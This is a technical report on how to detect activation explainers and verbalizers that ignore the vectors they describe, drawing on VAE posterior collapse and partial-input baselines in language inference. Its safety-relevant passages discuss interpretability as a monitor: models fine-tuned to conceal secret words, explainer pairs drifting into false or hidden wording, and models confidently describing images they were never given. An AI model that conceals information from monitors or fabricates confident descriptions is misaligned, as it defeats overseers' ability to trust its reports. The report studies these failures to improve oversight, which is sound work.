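# Detecting explainer models that ignore the thing they are explaining

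## What it means for an explainer to ignore its input

At each layer and each position in the text, a large language model computes a vector of typically several thousand numbers, called an activation. Activations carry the model's intermediate results, but people cannot read them directly. An explainer is a model or automatic procedure that describes such a vector in words, and the network it describes is the target model. Many recent explainers are themselves language models that take the activation as input; these are called verbalizers. Other explainers describe a neuron, a learned feature or a decision. The definitions below apply to them too, with "vector" standing for whatever they receive.

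An explainer that ignores its input would give much the same description for a different vector. The description is fluent and often correct, so the output alone does not reveal the failure.

In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break that follows. Their verbalizer received that one vector inside a fixed prompt, and none of the poem. It wrote five short paragraphs that described playful verse and a joke with a rabbit in the punchline, and included several guesses at the closing line. Opus 4.6 did go on to end the couplet with "a starving rabbit", but the paragraphs also mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header and a request for help with rhymes, neither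 of which was in the prompt given to Opus 4.6.

The rabbit seems to have come from the vector, but the header may have come from somewhere else. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the target model's activation, the rhyme changed about half the time.

### Ignoring, in probabilities and in bits

A verbalizer samples its words, so one vector yields a different paragraph on every run. It is therefore best to think of an explainer as a probability distribution, p(e | v, c): the probability of explanation e given vector v and prompt c, where c covers everything else that goes in, such as instructions and questions. The explainer ignores the vector when

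p(e | v, c) = p(e | c)

for every v. Swapping one vector for another then leaves the probability of every possible explanation where it was. The right-hand side is the explainer's prior, meaning what it would output without the vector. Two paragraphs that differ are no proof that the vector matters, since sampling alone produces differences.

Mutual information puts a number on this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, so each bit halves the possibilities. Write H for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Then

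I(e; v | c) = H(e | c) − H(e | v, c),

which is the part of the variation among explanations that comes from the vectors and not from chance. The quantity is symmetric, so it also measures how far an explanation narrows down which vector went in. It equals zero exactly when the explainer ignores the vectors in question.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 vectors come from English news prose and 300 from other kinds of text. An explainer that always outputs "English news prose" is right 70% of the time, but its output carries no information, because a reader who already put the chance of news prose at 70% still puts it at 70% after seeing the output. An explainer that outputs "English news prose" for a random 70% of vectors and "something else" for the rest is right 58% of the time, and its output also carries zero bits. Sorting the vectors perfectly into the two kinds would carry 0.88 bits per vector.

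Accuracy can even rank an explainer that uses its input below one that ignores it. An explainer that recognises all 300 of the other texts but mislabels half of the news prose is right on only 650 vectors, fewer than the constant explainer. Its output still carries about 0.23 bits of information about the kind of text.

Long explanations can also carry little information about the input. An explainer that can produce only four different paragraphs conveys at most 2 bits (log₂ 4 = 2), whether each paragraph makes one claim or thirty. At best, it divides the 1,000 vectors into four groups of 250, while telling them all apart would take almost 10 bits. Once a reader knows which of the four paragraphs the explainer produced, the remaining claims in that paragraph add no information about the vector, even if they are true.

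Training does not reliably rule out explainers that ignore their input. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies the same failure in models that answer questions about images, where the image corresponds to the explainer's input vector. The paper proves that, under the standard training loss, the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly I(A; V | Q). This is the information that the image V adds about the answer A when the question Q is already known. If the answer to a question is "yes" 95 times in 100, the gap is at most 0.29 bits per answer, so ignoring the image increases the loss very little. Years earlier, researchers found a related problem, called posterior collapse, in text generators that ignored their latent code.

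The training objective for Anthropic's explainers, called verbalizers, discourages them from ignoring the activation entirely. A second model, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from each explanation, and the verbalizer earns reward when the estimate is close. The usual measure of closeness is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for always predicting the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If the explanations contained no information about the activations, no reconstructor could score above 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.8, so their verbalizers do not ignore the activation altogether.

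An explainer may also ignore its input only partially. It may use the vector under one prompt and not under another, or take the topic from the vector and the names and numbers from its prior. Its explanations may reflect only coarse differences between vectors, in which case its mutual information is high on a mixed collection of texts and close to zero on a collection of sports reports. Any figure for mutual information therefore applies only to a particular set of vectors. The total information in an explanation is what the first claim carries, plus what each later claim adds for a reader who already has the earlier ones. An explanation that opens with the right topic and continues with details typical of that topic may therefore carry all of its information in the opening sentence.

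### Four questions that are easy to confuse

We can ask four separate questions about an explainer's output: does it depend on the vector, how specific is that dependence, are its claims true, and do they add anything to the text that the target model was reading? A pair of sentences from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, helps to separate these questions: "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The table shows five imaginary explainers applied to an activation from the first sentence.

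| Output | Depends on the vector? | Specific? | True? | Adds to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is processing text", for every vector | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Someone lends a book", for either sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Bob lent Alice a book", with the names always reversed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Alice lent Bob a book" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "This model is concealing the word *moon*", where fine-tuning taught it to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

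An explainer can easily make true claims that don't depend on its input, as the top row shows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures a claim's informativeness as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations of which the claim is true. A claim true of every activation scores zero, and one true of an eighth of them scores 3 bits.

The explanation "Someone lends a book" passes a test of dependence, because a vector from a weather report would change the output, but it fails on specificity because it doesn't say who lent the book. Lek and colleagues test specificity with hard negatives, which are mismatched examples that share the right example's topic and wording but differ in the relevant fact. A judge model answers "Who lent the book?" once from the right explanation and once from the hard negative's explanation. If the correct answer is equally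 probable both times, the explanation scores zero.

The explainer that reverses the names carries the full bit about who lent the book, yet it is wrong every time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction cannot exclude such cases, because a reconstructor needs only a sentence that identifies the activation, not one that describes it correctly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed this on a small scale, training small verbalizers and reconstructors on synthetic stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs, the pair came to rely on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own explainers, where paraphrase and translation into French barely lowered the FVE. Those checks would expose meaning hidden in the phrasing, but they would miss a consistent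 swap of Alice for Bob, because the swap would survive translation.

Milder versions of this occur in ordinary use. Lek and colleagues print an explanation of a text that gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but it gives three different names, all wrong.

An auditor who has the prompt learns nothing even from a correct explanation such as "Alice lent Bob a book". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "privileged information" only for what can be learned from a model's internal states but not from black-box access, such as prompting. A verbalizer can appear to supply privileged information when it is only recovering the nearby text from the activation and reasoning from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion.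 Denamganaï proved that an explanation contains no information beyond the transcript about any fact that the transcript settles.

However, an explanation can make information easier to use even when the text already contains it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essayist's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it did better from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Whether an explanation adds anything to the text therefore depends partly on who would otherwise read the text.

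The clearest cases are those where no reader could work out the answer from the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of one model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word (moon, ship or snow), and gave them identical prompts containing none of these words. Across four base models, explanations included the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Only the weights differed between copies, so this result passes on all four questions.

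### Where vector-free output comes from

Output that owes nothing to the vector has four main sources, and they often mix.

The simplest way for an explainer to ignore its input is to rely on base rates, giving answers that are common whatever the input. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested an activation oracle, a verbalizer that answers questions about activations (a design tested by Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Activation Oracles*). They asked it to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target model had written any. A longer account of the experiments, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's less likely outputs,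 so its probabilities may have shifted with the activation even though its answers did not. Base rates can also inflate test results. On one collection of attacks on chatbots, Torrielli and colleagues found that 68% to 86% of all explanations counted as being about the threat, so an explanation from a randomly chosen position would usually count as a success.

Stock phrases come from training. Anthropic's verbalizers start by imitating summaries that another Claude model wrote, and they keep the style of those summaries, short paragraphs under bold headings, to the end of training. The style is harmless in itself, but stock words can do harm when they displace an answer that the vector supports. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had four oracles name a word that a target model was hiding, and found that generic guesses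 such as "secret" took probability away from the real word. Scoring 20 candidate words directly raised accuracy on every oracle, and more than doubled it in the best case, though part of that gain must come from the shorter list of options.

A model can infer the answer from the question alone. Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial models image questions from ten domains without the images. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Prompts to verbalizers contain similar cues. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" implies that there is a secret word.

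Finally, a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge. The oracle for Qwen3 is a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it learned about the Tiananmen protests from the same data as its target. When asked what the target was hiding about the protests, it gave informative answers without any activations, and these were sometimes better than its answers with activations. A verbalizer can also use general knowledge to add details to a topic that did come from the vector. In one of Anthropic's examples, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned.

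All of these sources yield plausible text, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the explainer used its input. It would be strong evidence only if an explainer that ignored its input were much less likely to produce one. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, and under instructions common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. Ahmed and colleagues later tested open models. Before any corrective training, these models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of questions paired with a blank or wrong image.

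Even if a model with a real image always described it confidently, a confident description would be weak evidence that the model had one. A reader who starts at even odds should move to about 63% if models without an image give confident descriptions 60% of the time, and to 53% if they do so 90% of the time. A correct detail that is unlikely under the prior is much stronger evidence. An explainer that ignores its vector and guesses among twenty equally likely words will name the hidden word 5% of the time. If an explainer that uses the vector succeeds half the time, one correct answer moves even odds to 91%.

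## 2015 to 2021: text generators that ignored their latent code

Researchers encountered posterior collapse while trying to give language models a single representation of a whole sentence's topic or style. Standard language models write one word at a time and have no such representation. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tried to add one with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses each sentence into a short vector and then rebuilds the sentence from it.

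The first network, the encoder, takes a sentence x and outputs a probability distribution over vectors, q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension. Training draws one vector z, the latent code, from that distribution. The second network, the decoder, takes z and assigns a probability p(x | z) to the original sentence. A fixed distribution p(z), normally the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) in every dimension, describes the codes to expect before the encoder is given a sentence. The standard name for p(z) is the prior, but this report calls it the code prior because it is a distribution over codes, not explanations.

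Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the average E runs over codes drawn from q(z | x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges the encoder for moving away from the code prior. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(z | x) − log p(z) over the same codes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Without this charge, the encoder would shrink σ to almost nothing and give every sentence its own isolated point, and a code drawn from the code prior would then usually decode to nonsense. The whole expression never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives the sentence.

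### Why a strong decoder can do without the code

Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all of their straightforward training runs ended with q(z | x) equal to the code prior for every sentence. The KL term was zero, and the decoder had become an ordinary language model.

Their decoder predicted each word from the code and the true words before it. A decoder of this kind can represent every possible distribution over sentences without a code, because the probability of any sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) proved in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* that a model can ignore its code and still fit the data perfectly if and only if the independence assumptions built into its decoder hold in the data. A word-by-word decoder always meets this condition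 because it assumes no independence. A decoder that draws every pixel of an image independently, given the code, does not meet it, because neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated and the decoder needs the code to capture those correlations.

Bowman and colleagues' results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, show how small the incentive to use the code is. A plain language model had a loss of 100 nats per sentence. With some help in training, the VAE lowered the reconstruction loss to 99 but added a KL term of 2, for a total of 101. The researchers then hid all the preceding words from the decoder. The loss rose to 135 without a code, but only to 125 with one, of which 110 was reconstruction loss and 15 was the KL term. The code reduced the total loss only when the decoder could not get the same information from the preceding words.

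Training also makes collapse more likely. Each sampled code is noisy, and the decoder can avoid that noise by ignoring the code. Once it does, almost no training signal reaches the encoder, so the encoder has little chance to learn useful codes.

A model that ignores its latent code can still produce fluent and varied text. Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019), in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*, drew many codes for a collapsed model and had the decoder choose the most probable word at every step, so that only the code could cause variation. The decoder wrote the same sentence about a company's net income every time. When it sampled its words instead, it produced different, well-formed sentences.

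### Collapse in the model and collapse in the encoder

"Posterior" can refer to two distributions in a VAE. One is the encoder's output, q(z | x). The other follows from the decoder by Bayes' rule, p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x), and gives how likely each code z is to have produced the sentence x. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) calls it model collapse when p(z | x) equals the prior p(z), and inference collapse when q(z | x) does.

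To see which came first, they trained a VAE with a one-number code on synthetic sequences and tracked both distributions for 500 of them. Both distributions initially matched the code prior. The decoder then began to respond to the code, so p(z | x) moved away from the prior for some sequences. The encoder lagged behind, still producing much the same distribution for every sequence. Because the codes carried no information about the sequences, responding to them did not help the decoder, and it gradually stopped doing so.

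The two kinds of collapse need separate tests. *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context* (Kuzina and Tomczak, 2023) explains that model collapse in a VAE with a single layer of codes occurs exactly when p(x | z) does not depend on z. The encoder can collapse without model collapse, because it may be too limited to match a decoder that does respond to z. An encoder can also send informative codes to a decoder that ignores them.

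### Four diagnostics and what they miss

The most common diagnostic is the average KL over all inputs. For one Gaussian dimension,

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

An average KL of zero means that every input receives the same code distribution, so the code carries no information. A positive average does not guarantee that the code is informative. Suppose the encoder outputs N(1, 1) for every input. The KL is then ½(1 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0.5 nats, even though the code's distribution does not depend on the input. With 32 such dimensions, the KL would be 16 nats and the code would still carry no information.

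To separate the two cases, let q(z) be the average of q(z | x) over all inputs, known as the aggregate posterior. Subtracting and adding log q(z) inside the average KL gives

E[log q(z | x) − log p(z)] = E[log q(z | x) − log q(z)] + E[log q(z) − log p(z)].

The first term on the right is the mutual information I(x; z), and the second is KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), the gap between the aggregate posterior and the code prior. In the example, q(z) is also N(1, 1), so the gap is the full 0.5 nats and the mutual information is zero. Since the gap is never negative, the mutual information can't exceed the average KL. In one training run on Yelp reviews, He and colleagues saw the KL rise early on while the mutual information stayed small.

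Mutual information is the better measure, but it is hard to estimate because q(z) is an average over the whole dataset. If the estimate averages over only N inputs, including the one that produced the code, it can hardly exceed ln N. On a set of handwritten characters, He and colleagues report average KLs from 10 to 70 nats across four settings, but mutual information between 3.84 and 3.93 nats in all of them. Menon, Blei and Vondrick (2022), in *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse*, followed the same protocol with batches of 50 images. Since ln 50 is 3.91, the true mutual information may well have been higher than He and colleagues report.

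A third diagnostic counts active units, meaning dimensions whose mean changes noticeably from one input to another. Dimension u is active if

Var(μ_u(x)) > 0.01,

where the variance is taken over inputs. This is cheap and needs no estimate of q(z), but the threshold is low. The following results, for a 32-dimensional code trained on Yahoo questions and answers, show how far the three measures can diverge.

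| Model | Average KL (nats) | Estimated mutual information (nats) | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE (He and colleagues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| KL term multiplied by 0.2 (He and colleagues) | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Extra connections from code to decoder (Menon and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Extra encoder training (He and colleagues) | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The model with extra connections has seven active units and practically no mutual information. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) gives a bound that explains how this can happen. If the noise σ is the same for all inputs, a dimension carries at most ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats. With Var(μ) = 0.01 and σ = 1, that is 0.005 nats, so seven dimensions just above the threshold carry at most 0.035 nats in total. Conversely, an encoder that kept μ fixed and varied σ with the input would convey information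 without any active units.

None of these three measures involves the decoder's output. The fourth does. It gives the decoder a code z′ from a different input and measures how much probability the original sentence loses:

E[log p(x | z) − log p(x | z′)].

If the decoder ignores its code, the result is zero, however much information the code contains. Pelsmaeker and Aziz used a similar test. They compared the decoder's next-word accuracy when the code came from the right sentence with its accuracy when the code was drawn from the prior. The difference was 0.0 for the standard VAE and 5 to 7 percentage points for most of the models trained to avoid collapse. *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (2019) reports a related check in which words in the input were swapped. Increasing the number of swaps from one to four raised a standard VAE's reconstruction loss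 only from 33.10 to 33.12, but raised that of an autoencoder without the KL term from 26 to 63.

A test that finds no effect from the code is convincing only if it also finds an effect where the code is known to matter. *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) includes such a check for a robot controller built as a VAE, whose decoder predicts arm movements from camera images, joint positions and a code. In six training runs, shuffling the codes between examples or setting them to zero changed the reconstruction error by no more than 1%. In a model trained without the KL penalty, using the codes instead of zeros reduced the error by 84%, so the test could detect a useful code.

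Shuffling has limitations too. If z′ comes from a random sentence, a decoder that takes only the topic from its code can still show a large loss. The test also measures only what the code adds to the preceding words. A code may contain a whole sentence yet make little difference to the prediction of later words, because the decoder can predict them from the earlier ones.

### Remedies, and how well they worked

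Bowman and colleagues' first remedy, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the encoder is penalized little at first for putting information into the code. Free bits, a later method, replaces the KL term with max(r, KL), so encoding up to r nats does not increase the loss. Other researchers, like Bowman and colleagues, weakened the decoder, for instance by replacing some of the preceding words with a blank token.

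Results varied with the data. On the Penn Treebank, Pelsmaeker and Aziz found that annealing left a KL of 3.3 nats and that free bits reached the intended 5. Blanking out words at a rate that fell to zero during training ended in collapse. On the larger Yahoo and Yelp collections, He and colleagues found that annealing ended in collapse too. They proposed updating the encoder many times for each decoder update until the mutual information stopped rising. This prevented collapse on both collections but took two to four times as long as standard training.

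But preventing collapse hardly improved the fit. On the Yahoo texts, the extra encoder training reduced the loss from 329.0 to 328.2 nats per text, while a plain language model without a latent code scored 328.0. The training loss is therefore a poor way to detect collapse.

Diagnostics can also improve without the code becoming useful. In Kang's robot controller, a generous allowance of free bits activated as many as all 32 dimensions of the code, but the decoder's reconstructions were barely better than with a code of zeros. Free bits reduce the encoder's penalty for sending information, but they don't make the decoder use it.

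### Readable content in collapsed dimensions

Clapham and colleagues later showed that three quantities all measure how unpredictable μ is, under different assumptions about its distribution: the part of the KL that depends on μ, the variance used to count active units, and the entropy of μ. They then trained 180 autoencoders of four types on three image datasets. In the 96 models where only some dimensions had collapsed, the active-unit rule and a separately calibrated entropy threshold disagreed on 52 of about 5,900 dimensions, or fewer than 1%. Collapsed and active dimensions lay so far apart that almost any threshold would have separated them.

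Yet a dimension that counts as collapsed on every measure can still contain readable information. The researchers rescaled every dimension of the encoder's means to the same variance and trained simple classifiers on them. For one type of VAE, trained on photographs of toys, classifiers using only the active dimensions identified the toy's category 63.8% of the time. Adding the collapsed dimensions raised this to 96.7%, while adding random noise instead did not help. That encoder received the category as an input, so some of the gain could come from a faint copy of it. But the collapsed dimensions also improved predictions of the toy's orientation, which is independent of its category. In an ordinary VAE with far more dimensions than it needed, a classifier using only the 118 collapsed dimensions, without rescaling, identified which of three shapes an image showed 53.7% of the time.

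The decoder could not have used these traces, because it receives a sampled code rather than the mean. In a collapsed dimension, the sampling noise has a variance of about 1, while the means for different categories differ by about 0.01. When Clapham and colleagues ran their classifiers on sampled codes, accuracy from the collapsed dimensions fell to chance. These experiments all used images, so it is still unknown whether VAEs for text keep similar traces.

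This matters for explainers because researchers often train classifiers on activations to find out what they contain. A successful classifier shows that the information is in the vector, but not that a verbalizer given the same vector uses that information.

### From latent codes to activations

A verbalizer is a decoder whose code is the activation. It conditions each word on the previous words of its explanation, which makes it a strong decoder that can produce plausible explanations without using the activation. But it lacks a VAE's encoder. The target model computes the activation, normally as a single vector rather than a distribution, and was not trained to keep its activations close to a code prior, so the encoder-side KL has no counterpart here. Counting active units would not help either, because most coordinates of an activation vary from text to text regardless of the verbalizer.

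The shuffling test carries over directly. For an explanation e, its own vector v and a mismatched vector v′, the likelihood gap is

log p(e | v, c) − log p(e | v′, c),

with the same prompt c in both terms. It is zero for every e, v and v′ exactly when the verbalizer ignores its vector. The test requires access to the verbalizer's word probabilities, but no judge model and no knowledge of what the vector really represents. The gap is also a sum over the words of the explanation, so it shows whether the vector matters beyond the opening sentence. (In 2026, researchers also used a loss gap of this kind to tune a verbalizer.)

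The average gap is usually larger than the mutual information. For example, a verbalizer might choose between two explanations for two equally common vectors, giving each vector its own explanation 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The average gap is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.5 bits. The mutual information is only 0.53 bits, and with two vectors it could never exceed 1 bit. An estimate of mutual information should compare p(e | v, c) with the average of p(e | v′, c) over a large set of vectors that includes v. As before, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits with N vectors.

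The meaning of the gap also depends on who wrote e. If the verbalizer wrote it, the gap measures how much the verbalizer depends on the vector, so a verbalizer that always reverses Alice and Bob still scores well. If e is a correct reference description and v′ comes from the sentence with Alice and Bob swapped, the same verbalizer gets a negative gap, because it gives e a higher probability with v′ than with the original vector. Scoring both kinds of text therefore distinguishes a verbalizer that ignores the vector from one that consistently misreads it.

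## 2018 to 2022: baselines that hide part of the input

Shuffling latent codes tests a particular model, whereas researchers in language understanding started with the data. They asked how well a system could score on a benchmark without part of the input. Such a system is called a partial-input baseline, and the best-known examples come from natural language inference.

In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" that it is definitely false, and "neutral" that it might be true. The instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large dataset, paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)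 and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). Without the premise, nobody should be able to tell which label belongs to "There are animals outdoors", because it is true of some scenes and false of others.

The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI each received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that this procedure left clues to the label in the hypotheses. They trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. fastText is a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and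 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The classifier had learned the workers' habits. To write something certainly true, they replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were signs of entailment. Neutral hypotheses often added a detail the premise left open, such as "tall", "sad" or a purpose. Contradictions contained "nobody" and "never", but also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. None of these words was very common, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the example in their instructions, which contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

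Labels are even easier to guess when a language model writes the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4 and two other models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in hypotheses meant to contradict the premise. Tests for explainers could have the same flaw if a language model writes their questions and answers.

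### What a strong baseline shows

Call the hidden part of the input x₁, the visible part x₂ and the right answer y. The best accuracy that any system can reach without x₁ is

E[max_y p(y | x₂)],

the probability of the likeliest answer given x₂, averaged over examples. Apart from sampling error, a partial-input baseline gives a lower bound on this number. The 67% therefore shows that a system can label at least two thirds of SNLI correctly without reading a premise.

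If a baseline that sees only the hypothesis predicts the labels well, then many labels in the dataset can be predicted without the premise. This does not show that a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise, because that is a different model and might reach the same answers by comparing the two sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test examples into "easy" ones, which fastText got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and ran three leading models on both groups. On SNLI the models scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on cues in the hypothesis. The gap suggests that the cues helped, but the models must also have used other information, because a model that used only fastText's cues would have got almost every hard example wrong.

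Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They fine-tuned one version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on both premises and hypotheses, which scored 91%. They then selected examples that the hypothesis-only version or a simple bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain cues to the label. They rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct.

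For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. The edited premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is now true. Any cues in the hypothesis still point to the old label, and a model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer.

The full-input RoBERTa correctly labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% of another 300 from a related task, which asks whether a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The bag-of-words classifier also received the full input but scored only 16% and 24%, partly because its own correct answers had been used in selecting the examples. RoBERTa was right in only 42% of the 50 cases where the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, despite the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%.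 Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a strong one means that a model might be ignoring the context, but does not prove that it is.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) similarly found that 12 large language models often beat chance on multiple-choice questions when they saw only the answer options. They then built 820 questions, paired so that both questions in a pair had the same two options but different right answers, which meant the options alone could not reveal the answer. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. This makes it unlikely that the best models ranked highest because they exploited the options, although a weakness that all 12 shared equally would not have affected the ranking.

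A baseline may also score well by inferring the hidden part of the input, rather than by using trivial cues in the visible part. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave models only the answer options from a set of school science questions, and GPT-5 chose correctly 56% of the time. The models' written reasoning often included a guess at the missing question. When a model made such a guess and then answered correctly, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. An explainer that reasoned this way from its prompt would still not be using the vector.

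### Swapping the hidden part

*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) used a quicker test than editing premises by hand. It took models that answer questions about images, paired each question with an image from another example, and measured how far accuracy fell. By this measure, newer, more accurate models tended to rely less on the image than older ones did. But the measure can miss a model that uses its input to give wrong answers. An explainer that always reversed Alice and Bob would already have zero accuracy, so shuffling its vectors could not lower it.

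In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) counted changed predictions instead. They paired each hypothesis with five random premises. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that had predicted "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its prediction. Deleting the premise would be a worse test, because the model was never trained on lone hypotheses and might change its prediction for that reason alone.

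On MultiNLI, where the best hypothesis-only model scored 62%, full-input models changed between 47% and 82% of these predictions. Some of them often ignored the premise, so Srikanth and Rudinger's finding does not hold everywhere. But on three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat always guessing the most common answer by 32 to 71 percentage points, and full-input models changed more than 95% of their predictions. A strong baseline therefore did not predict whether a model ignored part of its input.

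Accuracy also did not predict how often a model changed its predictions. When Elazar and colleagues put more worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but the share of MultiNLI predictions it changed fell from 93% to 62%. When they added mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to T5-large's training data, the share it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

A model that changes every prediction may still use very little of the premise. Random sentences rarely share many words, so a model that only checked for shared words would pass.

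### What a weak baseline shows

A model can score well without real use of the full input even when a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with a constructed dataset. In its simplest form, every premise and every hypothesis is a single code word. Premise A is labelled entailment with hypothesis B, contradiction with F and neutral with D. The other two premises are paired with the same three hypotheses, but with the labels in a different order. Each code word occurs equally often with each label, so neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both can score 100% by memorising the nine pairs.

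Feng and colleagues then found a milder version in SNLI itself. Their classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Given the hypothesis and just the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which would normally count as hard. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The classifier correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues consider such a noun useless to a human reader, though someone who knew the captions well might make the same guess. A model can therefore beat the hypothesis-only baseline with one word of the premise, and an explainer might similarly beat its baseline with only the topic of the vector.

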